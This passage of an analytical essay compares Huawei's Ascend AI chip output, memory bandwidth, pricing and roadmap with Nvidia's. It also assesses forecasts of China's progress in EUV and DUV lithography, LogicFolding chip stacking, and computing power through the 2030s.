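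His median case was therefore probably too low, as were other forecasts from that autumn. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend models. Since a 910C contains two dies, that suggests roughly 800,000 finished chips, well short of Epoch's estimate.

The underestimate for 2025 was larger. In the interview, McGuire leaned towards the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips for the year. IDC counted more than 300,000 in the first half alone, although its count may include smaller chips that Commerce left out. Epoch AI now puts the full year at 800,000, the number McGuire used in his high case and described as very aggressive. His argument still holds because he had also tested it with that number.

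He was right that the 950 has less peak arithmetic performance than the 910C. His prediction that Ascend chips wouldn't improve markedly in the following years looks less accurate. Huawei now plans for the 970 to have seven times the 950's 4-bit performance and 3.6 times its 8-bit performance. The new dates also affect his forecast for 2027, in which Huawei makes only 950s. If half of the 4 million chips in the high case were 960s, with twice the 950's 8-bit performance, Huawei's share would be about 3% rather than 2%.

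Those are still plans, though Huawei had the first 950 in mass production in early 2026, as promised. Its larger systems are harder to judge, because it announced a SuperPoD of up to 8,192 chips but the one it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, as Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei also acknowledged in September that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand in China, a shortage McGuire had predicted.

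Reuters nevertheless presented the IDC figures as evidence that Huawei was closing the gap with Nvidia, meaning the gap in market share within China, where Huawei had 28% of shipments and Nvidia 34%. Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44% in a year, with Washington restricting what it may sell and Beijing requiring Chinese companies to seek approval before importing its chips. Under those conditions, Huawei can gain on Nvidia in China while Nvidia's lead in world production stays the same or grows.

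### Memory bandwidth and price

Peak arithmetic is also the comparison most favorable to Nvidia. The B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic of the 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth, at 8 terabytes a second against 4. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast large language models run, so the smaller ratio may be closer to the difference a company running them would see.

Price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000.

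| Comparison | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.75 times |
| 4-bit operations a second per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes a second | 4 terabytes a second | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes a second | 0.2 gigabytes a second | None |

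Huawei has competed on price before. Blablová and Rahman found that the Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's arithmetic performance at a third of the price.

The tie in bandwidth per dollar is a weak result, however, because Huawei hasn't published an official price. If the 950DT cost $30,000, Nvidia's B300 would provide 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese buyers also can't choose between the two chips, since American rules bar the B300 from China. And even if the 950DT is excellent value, a Chinese company may be unable to get enough of them.

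Measuring memory bandwidth doesn't change the gap in total output much either. Epoch estimates that the 240,000 950DTs Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM would provide 1.4% of the memory bandwidth that Nvidia ships. Adding the other 1.26 million Ascend chips, most of which have slower memory, brings Huawei to between 5% and 6%. That is higher than 3.8%, but Nvidia would still ship nearly 20 times as much bandwidth.

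Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth per chip will grow again when Rubin arrives with 22 terabytes a second, 5.5 times as much as Huawei's 950DT. Huawei plans 9.6 terabytes a second for the first version of the 960, which would cut the ratio to 2.3. Bandwidth is therefore better evidence that the gap is holding than that it is widening, and the gap looks considerably smaller by this measure.

### Whose chips should count?

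Using Huawei and Nvidia to compare China with the United States leaves out other chip designers in both countries. In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, four other Chinese designers together shipped about two thirds as many chips as Huawei. If those chips were as good as the average Ascend, which may overrate them, Chinese production would equal about 6.4% of Nvidia's. McGuire estimated that Google's own AI chips added 34% to Nvidia's computing power in 2025. Adding Google at that rate lowers the Chinese figure to just under 5% of the combined American total, so including these other designers changes the comparison only slightly.

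A harder objection to answer is that Nvidia sells to the whole world, while a race to advanced AI is between a few developers. No American company gets 23 million H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have similar arithmetic performance to H100s. On paper, Huawei's production for 2026 is more than three times that. If Beijing gave all of it to one developer, the resulting cluster would be very large by 2025 standards.

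McGuire accepted part of this when Schneider put it to him in the ChinaTalk interview. He thought China might be able to support one company as a real competitor if it concentrated its chips there and gave up exporting them. But the rest of the Chinese market would then be short of chips, and he expected the requirements of frontier models to grow faster than Chinese production. In his CFR analysis, he notes that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018.

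American developers would also still have more computing power. Suppose American buyers take 60% of Nvidia's 2026 production and five companies divide it equally. Each gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, three times Huawei's total. A threefold lead over a single Chinese developer is far smaller than Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in production, and clever engineering has a much better chance of making up for it. But the lead is only threefold if China gives one company every Ascend chip it makes that year.

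## The view that Chinese hardware was underestimated

Huawei's executives, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and some industry analysts think outsiders have underrated Chinese chipmaking. Those who think so mostly judge it against what the export controls should have allowed, whereas McGuire and Epoch AI judge it against Nvidia. A chip can therefore surprise the first group even if McGuire and Epoch AI see it as more evidence of a lag.

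### The phone chip of 2023

The first big surprise was the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that Huawei released in 2023. SMIC made it on N+2, a 7nm-class process, even though the October 2022 equipment controls were supposed to keep SMIC from producing such a chip in volume.

Writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis less than a year after those controls, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared them a failure in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. They judged N+2 to be about as dense as TSMC's 7nm process from 2018. They also found that the Kirin and a Qualcomm phone chip from 2022 shared a small processor core, Arm's A510, so differences between the two cores would mostly reflect the manufacturing. Samsung had made the Qualcomm chip on a 4nm-class process, yet the two cores were about equal in speed and power use. Samsung's process had poor yields, so the comparison makes SMIC look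 somewhat better than it should.

Patel and colleagues thought SMIC's yield was good, although some commentators claimed that only 10% of its chips worked. Their Chinese sources put the defect density at about 0.14, roughly twice TSMC's. Phones with the chip also varied little in performance, whereas a manufacturer with few working chips usually has to accept uneven ones. They said that none of this was conclusive.

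A good yield on phone chips doesn't guarantee one on AI chips, which are much larger. If the 0.14 means defects per square centimetre, the usual unit, the exponential formula gives these yields:

*137 mm² die: e^(−0.14 × 1.37) ≈ 83%*

*800 mm² die: e^(−0.14 × 8) ≈ 33%*

Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million dies a year for chips like the H100, assuming a 50% yield. Their own defect figure gives about 7 million. Huawei made roughly 800,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than either estimate. SMIC also had phone chips to make, and Huawei ran short of memory.

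Their more specific forecasts did better.

| Forecast of September 2023 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese chips as good as Nvidia's A100, from SMIC's 7nm process, in significant volume within two years | Right about performance; Huawei also relied on dies from TSMC |
| A "true 5nm" chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026, on a process that could pass 130 million transistors per square millimetre | SMIC's N+3 process is in mass production, at 113 million |
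| Chinese chips better than the H100 "well within sight" | Not yet in peak arithmetic; Huawei plans to match it at 8 bits in 2027 |

The 5nm forecast assumed that the restrictions would stay as they were. Washington tightened them the following month and again in 2024, so a partial miss doesn't count heavily against it. Patel and colleagues also thought the United States and its allies could halt Chinese chipmaking by restricting more equipment, materials and servicing. They thought Washington had underestimated what SMIC could do with the machines it was still allowed to buy. That is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view that stricter controls would delay China by years.

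### What Huawei promised

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, makes a more modest claim than Huang's "nanoseconds behind". In his keynote that September, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he conceded that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". He promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last, and larger systems to make up for weaker chips.

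By Xu's own figures, Huawei's systems have to make up for much weaker chips. He compared a planned SuperPoD with a planned Nvidia system and said Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors but only 6.7 times as much computing power. Each Nvidia processor is therefore about 8.5 times as powerful. Nvidia was counting each die as a processor, and each package holds two, so the gap per packaged chip is about 17 times, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for 2027.

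The first two chips in the table below went on sale before Huawei published its roadmap, so they have no promised dates to check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C's memory, and TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that its mass production began in the first quarter of 2025. The 910C joins two 910Bs in one package, so the 910B's figures in the table are half of the 910C's.

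| Chip | Promised | Actual date, or current plan | Operations a second | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | – | In volume by 2024 | About 375 trillion (16-bit) | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | – | Mass production in Q1 2025 | About 750 trillion (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | Mass production in Q1 2026; supply still limited in September | 1 quadrillion (8-bit), 2 quadrillion (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
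| 950DT | Q4 2026 | On Huawei's cloud from August 2026; bulk deliveries around the turn of the year | Same as 950PR | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version | 4 TB/s |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | DT version planned for Q1 2027, PR version for Q3 | 2 quadrillion (8-bit); 4 quadrillion (DT) or 8 quadrillion (PR) (4-bit) | 288 GB (DT) | 9.6 TB/s (DT) |

The 950PR reached mass production on time, but large deliveries took longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), customers received samples in January, and full-scale shipments were to follow only in the second half. Xu still described the total supply as "not very big" at a press roundtable on 17 September, according to Huawei's summary (2026). That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, half of which are 950PRs.

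### Is the 960 early and the 950DT late?

Reports that Huawei's Ascend 960 is nine months early are right about only one version, the 960DT. Huawei moved the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one at its September conference, according to a Reuters account in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Huawei doesn't seem to have gained the time by weakening the 960DT. Its memory and bandwidth in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) match those given for the 960 in *Huawei Connect 2025*, a summary of the original roadmap by the analyst firm Forrester.

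But Huawei has promised only to have the chip ready by then. The 950DT shows how far bulk deliveries can lag behind a chip's first appearance. Xu had promised both the chip and its SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026. The chip reached Huawei's own cloud in August, and TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the start of commercial service in China, on clusters of 1,024 chips. Yet in mid-September Huawei was still testing the SuperPoDs it intends to sell to customers for training.

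The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported on 2 December, in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), that Xu now expects bulk deliveries of these systems at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. That is a delay of a few months at most, and none if deliveries start in December. New customers face a much longer wait because demand jumped after the United States tightened its chip controls again in November. Some companies that ordered in the past two months won't get their chips until the second half of 2027.

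Some of the surprise at Huawei's pace comes from treating announcements as deliveries. In the Associated Press's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), a consultant marvels that Huawei upgraded its SuperPoD in a year, and the article dates the earlier model to late 2025. Huawei announced that model in September 2025 but hadn't yet delivered it in quantity when it presented the next one.

### Sales, orders and market share

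Huawei's growth is still impressive. Huawei's yearly output of Ascend chips has grown more than sevenfold since 2024, if Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right. Huawei's count of installed systems has also risen. Xu reported more than 300 SuperPoDs in September 2025, each with up to 384 of the 910C chips, and TechNode reported more than 1,000 a year later. At full size, 1,000 of these systems contain 384,000 chips. But much of the early growth depended on foreign dies and memory.

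Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The forecast is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies. Part of the demand followed the release of DeepSeek's V4 model, which DeepSeek had adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips, and the price of one of those chips, the 950PR, reportedly rose by about 20%.

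The revenue and production figures don't fit together well. Dividing revenue by production gives about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, the 320,000 it projects for 2026 would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other 1.2 million chips. Huawei may be making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, charging less, or booking some of the revenue in 2027. The $12 billion revenue figure for 2026 may also be out of date. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026) says China Mobile, ByteDance and China Telecom alone have agreed to buy Ascend 950 products worth 112.8 billion yuan, roughly $16 billion. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and contracts of that size may include whole data-centre systems and deliveries over several years.

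Estimates of Huawei's market share conflict. Huang said earlier in 2026 that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". In September, Xu told reporters he thought Ascend had a larger share than Nvidia, though Huawei provided no data, according to Boursorama. IDC's count for the first half of the year put Nvidia ahead, at 34% to Huawei's 28%, and implies that Nvidia shipped about 695,000 chips.

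Xu may have been right by September, because Nvidia's shipments had been falling quickly, or he may have been referring to revenue. Huang's claim of zero is harder to reconcile with IDC's figures, but he may have meant only the advanced data-centre chips that Washington restricts.

### A market without Nvidia

Whichever figure is right, Huawei's rising market share is weaker evidence of the quality of its chips than it seems. In 2026 Nvidia had American licences to sell the H200 to Chinese customers, and had orders from them. But Tom's Hardware reports that Washington required the buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. No sale could satisfy both governments, and at the time of that report Nvidia hadn't shipped any H200s under the licences. It told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese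 data-centre market.

IDC's figures give a rough idea of how much this helped Huawei. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44% in a year, so it must have shipped about 1.24 million chips in the first half of 2025. If it had shipped the same number in the first half of 2026 and other companies' shipments had been unchanged, Huawei's share would have been about 22% instead of 28%. The true effect is probably larger, because some of Huawei's customers would have bought Nvidia chips instead. Epoch AI observes that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. However, Huawei's own shipments grew strongly between the two periods, and Nvidia's lost sales don't explain how Huawei was able to supply more chips.

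The investment bank Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, partly because Beijing wants Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. That drop would show that China can replace imports, though perhaps with considerably lower performance.

Huang says that American export policy has "already largely backfired". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it could be right even if Chinese chips aren't nearly as good as Nvidia's, because losing Nvidia as a supplier gives Chinese companies a reason to buy and improve mediocre domestic chips. According to Boursorama, Xu said China could not accept others deciding whether to sell it chips, and wanted complete self-sufficiency. China would still have that motive if Washington relaxed its controls.

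### Did the 950 improve on the 910C?

McGuire and Epoch AI both rate the 950 below the 910C in total processing performance, a measure that excludes any speed a chip gains by using numbers with fewer bits. That speed may matter a great deal to a company running a model, since the 910C would have to run an 8-bit floating-point model at its 16-bit speed.

| Measure | 910C | Ascend 950 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
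| Total processing performance | About 12,000 | 8,000 | One third lower |
| Speed on an 8-bit floating-point model | About 750 trillion operations a second | 1 quadrillion | One third higher |
| Speed on a 4-bit floating-point model | About 750 trillion | 2 quadrillion | 2.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s (PR), 4 TB/s (DT) | Halved (PR), one quarter higher (DT) |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 0.78 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 2.5 times |
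| Area of the logic dies | About 1,330 mm² | About 800 mm² | 40% smaller |

The 950DT is therefore a better chip for running models in the newer number formats, though it isn't a clear advance in raw arithmetic. The 950PR gives up half the memory bandwidth, so it only suits work that can tolerate the loss. The last row of the table is somewhat more favourable to Huawei. The 950 has two thirds of the 910C's processing performance on three fifths of the silicon, so it gets slightly more performance from each square millimetre, even though Huawei now relies much more on SMIC than on TSMC.

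The number format also explains some of the more flattering comparisons. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI, comparing 8-bit speeds, gives it about half an H100. The 950's 4-bit speed is almost the same as the H100's 8-bit speed, so comparing each chip's fastest format makes them look equal.

DeepSeek's measurements give stronger support to the view that outsiders underrate Ascend chips. 聯合新聞網 reports that a single 950DT runs DeepSeek's models at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, and that Chinese media put it slightly above the H200. The speed relative to the B200 is plausible because the 950DT's specifications list about a fifth of the B200's arithmetic performance and half of its memory bandwidth. If the H200 comparison is right, Huawei is little more than two years behind in running models, since the H200 went on sale in 2024. But DeepSeek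 knows the Ascend software unusually well, and the Nvidia figures come from separate public tests. The measurements also don't cover training, for which the Associated Press notes that Chinese developers still often rely on American chips.

### Which scenario claims are in trouble?

The AI Futures Project's forecast that Chinese chip production won't grow quickly enough to matter by 2027 is the claim most open to this criticism. In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, Huawei and four other Chinese designers supplied about 47% of the AI chips sold in China, compared with Nvidia's 34%. If that trend continues, most of the AI chips that Chinese companies buy at home in 2027 will be Chinese-designed. The forecast was too pessimistic if "matter" means keeping Chinese data centres supplied. But the group was writing about the race with American developers, and the forecast still holds in that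 sense because the chips Huawei produces provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

The group's view that Huawei needed TSMC's wafers to come close to the H100 also needs some correction. Huawei has now used SMIC's wafers to make a chip that is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but apparently runs DeepSeek's models about as fast as the H200.

Dean's figure of a three-year lag is still plausible, mainly because the lag varies so much depending on what is measured. If the 960DT arrives in early 2027, it will be more than four years behind Nvidia in 8-bit arithmetic but only a little over two years behind in memory bandwidth. Its bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second will exceed the 8 terabytes a second that Blackwell reached in late 2024. Anthropic's premise that Chinese chipmakers remain years behind holds on both measures.

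Events since 2023 lend some support to Aschenbrenner, since Huawei has turned SMIC's 7nm-class processes and the Ascend line into a large business. But Huawei doesn't yet make chips in the volume his argument depends on. It can't meet demand even in China, and Xu has ruled out large-scale expansion abroad for that reason.

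## The view that the scenarios are right for 2027 and wrong for the 2030s

A three-year hardware lag could decide a race that ends in 2028 but matter much less in one that ends in 2038. The AI Futures Project takes this view of its own scenario and expects China to be in a stronger position if the crucial period comes in the 2030s.

The group also thinks China has a big advantage in energy, which might matter in the 2030s. It doesn't expect this to matter by 2028, because chips will be scarcer than electricity and the United States can probably build enough power capacity. But the group also believes that strict export controls could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later.

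The group's 2025 essay gives no calculation behind its dates for Chinese catch-up in the early or late 2030s.

### Parity by 2031?

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, gives a more exact date. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, noted that Huawei had reached 5nm a quarter earlier than he had predicted in 2023. He expects Huawei to catch up with the West by 2031 if it keeps gaining a quarter per node, which he equates with a new node every seven quarters.

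A gain of one quarter per node would be far too slow to close SMIC's gap with TSMC. SMIC's 7nm-class phone chip appeared in 2023, about five years after TSMC's 7nm process. Closing that 20-quarter gap would take 20 nodes, or 35 years.

The date makes more sense if the frontier is slowing down. TSMC is aiming for a 1.4nm-class process by 2029, according to Epoch AI. Leaving out an intermediate 1.6nm process, that is four nodes (5, 3, 2 and 1.4nm) in the 11 years since 2018, or 11 quarters each. If Huawei needs only seven, it gains four quarters every time:

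*lag at 1.4nm = 20 − 4 × (11 − 7) = 4 quarters*

Huawei would then reach 1.4nm in late 2030, about a year after TSMC, which is close to what Hutcheson predicts.

To stay on that schedule, Huawei needs a 3nm-class process by about March 2027, but it will almost certainly miss that date. The Ascend chip it plans for 2027 still uses SMIC's current process, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make nothing denser than a 5nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

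Hutcheson also cites Huawei's spending on research and development, which was 179.7 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in 2024. That is twice the combined research budgets of ASML and the four other leading makers of chipmaking equipment. He adds that copying a known solution is cheaper and faster than inventing one, and that lower prices in China make Huawei's budget equivalent to $93 billion. He therefore considers Huawei EUV technology "just a matter of time".

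The point about copying is stronger than the one about prices. The $93 billion figure implies that money buys nearly four times as much in China, yet Chinese recruiters have offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Huawei's research budget also pays for phones, cars and network equipment.

### The Shenzhen prototype

China has a prototype EUV machine. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips.

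ASML's machines make EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off the light, which mirrors then focus. ASML's machine is about as big as a school bus. The Chinese team couldn't make theirs that small, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. The Chinese machine's main weakness is its optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain anything comparable.

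Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people who knew about the project. They said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand. That can work for one prototype, but it won't provide enough parts for the dozens of machines in a production line.

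In September 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed to reporters that China was developing EUV equipment but said it still relied on DUV for advanced chips, according to Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*. He gave no date for production.

### From light to volume production

Making chips in volume takes more than producing the light. Some of the light is lost between the plasma and the wafer, so a machine needs a powerful source to expose wafers quickly. It also has to print each layer in exactly the right place and keep doing so for months without breaking down.

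The Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source in Shanghai in autumn 2026 that it rates at more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company didn't switch the source on and seems to measure its power at the plasma. ASML measures power after a mirror has collected the light, so its figures aren't comparable with Langdao's. Langdao says its source can run for over 100 hours and that a commercial version will take another three to five years.

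Fifteen watts is enough for experiments, since early ASML machines exposed wafers with no more than 11 watts in 2012. But according to Tom's Hardware, even the 125 to 150 watts of a later ASML generation is far too little for high-volume manufacturing.

ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long this takes. The company built its first working prototype in 2001, its machines were exposing wafers in 2012, and the first commercial chips followed seven years later, in 2019. If China also needs seven years, getting working chips from its prototype in 2028 would lead to commercial production in 2035, and getting them in 2030 would lead to commercial production in 2037.

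China may be quicker than that. Making a working chip is harder than exposing a wafer, so less work would remain afterward. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that Chinese EUV was technically feasible and that China benefits from knowing a commercial machine exists.

Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, also start from ASML's experience. Their starting estimate for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines is the late 2030s, which they adjust for advantages such as state support and the chance to learn from ASML's choices. Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project co-published this forecast. The starting estimate for EUV is about as late as the date the AI Futures Project gave in 2025 for a fully domestic supply chain under strict controls.

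Industry estimates from September 2026 give even later dates. In *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, Kyriasoglou and Engle quote Frank Rohmund, head of Zeiss's semiconductor division, who called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" but said Chinese progress was hard to measure. Analysts at the bank UBS expected at least a decade.

| Estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
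| Chinese government's goal, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| UBS | Domestic EUV technology | 2036 or later |
| Low and colleagues | Commercial-scale EUV machines | Late 2030s |
| Rohmund of Zeiss | Domestic EUV machines | About 2041 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different milestones. China could print a working chip in 2030 and still not have commercial machines until 2037. Rohmund and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also have reasons to play down a future competitor. In Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, Fouquet says China has "a very, very long way to go".

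Even if one machine worked, China would need many more. iFeng's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reports that ASML has 314 EUV machines running worldwide and 26 retired, with none in mainland China.

### The early DUV machine

The same forecast seemed badly wrong within six weeks. Low and colleagues had placed Chinese production of immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. These machines print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Potkin reported on 28 July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production. The company reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

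But the forecast was about commercial-scale production. James puts ASML's output at 130 machines a year, compared with China's five. The Chinese machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan warned that building a handful is different from building machines that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

China's DUV machines may also depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the flagship Chinese DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the report is right, China has assembled a DUV machine without mastering the optics. Optics are also the weak point of the EUV prototype, so the early start in DUV is only modest evidence that Chinese EUV will come early too.

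### How LogicFolding works

Huawei can also raise transistor density without finer printing. Its LogicFolding method stacks one layer of logic on top of another, so up to twice as many transistors of the same size fit over the same area.

Memory makers already stack dies to make HBM, joining the layers with solder bumps. The bumps are too large and too far apart to connect the parts of a single logic circuit split between two layers. Huawei instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two surfaces directly and allows many more connections.

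A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path. When designers fold a circuit across two layers, short vertical connections replace some of the long wires across the chip. Signals arrive sooner, and the designers can remove some of the buffers that speed up signals on long wires.

Stacking logic makes it even harder to move data in and out fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic. In a normal AI package, data enters and leaves through the edges of the logic die. If a die's width doubles, its area and arithmetic performance can grow fourfold, but its edges only double in length. A second logic layer adds arithmetic performance without adding usable edge. Huawei's solution is to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that the connections can cover the whole face of the die.

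### The first folded chip

Huawei launched its Mate 90 phones on 1 October 2026, and some of them contain the first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The state newspaper Global Times reported that the Kirin 9050 series was in mass production and that its transistor density had risen by 53.5%. Huawei (2026) reports that the phone as a whole performs 31% better than the previous generation. These are the company's own figures.

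The density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, counting both layers against the area of one. A complete second layer would have doubled it to 310 million, so the gain matches a second layer over about half the chip. Epoch AI confirms that Huawei folded only the most critical parts.

Huawei also reports a 41% cut in power and a 13% increase in clock speed, but a buyer can't have both. It measured the power saving with the folded chip at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts for its predecessor. A processor's switching power rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so the lower settings alone would leave

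*(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 61%*

of the original power, a saving of 39%. What folding contributes, if Huawei's figures are right, is that the chip performs equally well at those settings. The 13% speed gain applies at the full 1.1 volts.

### From a phone chip to an Ascend

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in three more generations of phone chips before the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. A phone chip is much easier to stack because its dies are small. If 70% of Kirin-sized dies work, the same density of defects gives the following yields, before any losses in bonding:

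| Die | Area | Dies that work | Two-die stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Logic die of the Ascend 950's size | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Very large AI die | 800 mm² | 12% | Under 2% |

Epoch AI compares the phone chip with the 800-square-millimetre die. The middle row is a fairer guide to Huawei's chances, because Huawei already builds its AI chips from smaller dies. Spare circuits would keep some defective stacks usable, and a manufacturer that tests dies before bonding can discard the bad ones. But LogicFolding relies mostly on machines that bond whole wafers together, so a bad die on either wafer can ruin its stack.

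Heat is also a problem, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts while a phone chip draws perhaps 10. China's best experience with hybrid bonding comes from YMTC, which uses it for flash memory, but memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better.

On the other hand, Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, which gives its suppliers plenty of practice. American export rules also do not restrict most bonding equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, which suggests that Chinese companies are buying the machines while they can. Some of that equipment may be for memory chips rather than logic chips.

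The harder step comes in 2031, when Huawei aims for a density equivalent to a 1.4nm process. On its phone-chip roadmap, density rises by only about 5% a year to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the 2025 density would reach only 310 million, so Huawei needs denser layers, a third layer, or both. It hasn't said which. A third layer may need more vertical wires through the silicon, and export controls cover some of the equipment used to make them.

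A Huawei chip with that density would still contain 5nm-class transistors, and its power efficiency, yield and cost would be worse than those of a chip made on a 1.4nm process. An Ascend with two full logic layers also needs twice as much silicon from SMIC as a flat one with the same footprint, so LogicFolding can raise the performance of each chip without raising the total computing power Huawei gets from a given number of wafers. Yu told reporters that China's advanced production capacity already falls short of demand, and Ascend chips have to share it with phone chips.

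Nvidia also plans to stack logic. Its Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly use TSMC's 1.6nm-class process, and Epoch AI estimates that two layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. The unstacked Ascend 970 of the same year should have about 137 million, so Nvidia's density advantage would grow from two times to nearly four. If Huawei then folded an entire die of similar design in 2030, it would reach about 274 million, but that would only bring the gap back to roughly today's two times, and Nvidia may have a successor to Feynman by then.

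### Output in 2030 and after

Epoch AI has also roughly estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce in 2030, using assumptions that favour China. It assumes that Chinese memory makers will process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, which is eight times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic.

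Huawei's output then reaches 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, up from about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That is only 12% to 18% of the roughly 100 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. Other analysts expect China to process 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month rather than 2 million, which would reduce Huawei's total to between 8 million and 13 million if nothing else changed.

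Nvidia will probably grow over those two years, so the real gap in 2030 should be larger. The date when Huawei could close the gap depends on how fast each company grows. The table below starts from 15 million H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2030, the middle of Epoch's range.

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030 | Equal output if Huawei doubles every year | Equal output if Huawei triples every year |
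|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | About 2033 | About 2032 |
| 1.5 times | 225 million | About 2039 | About 2034 |
| 2 times | 400 million | Never | About 2038 |

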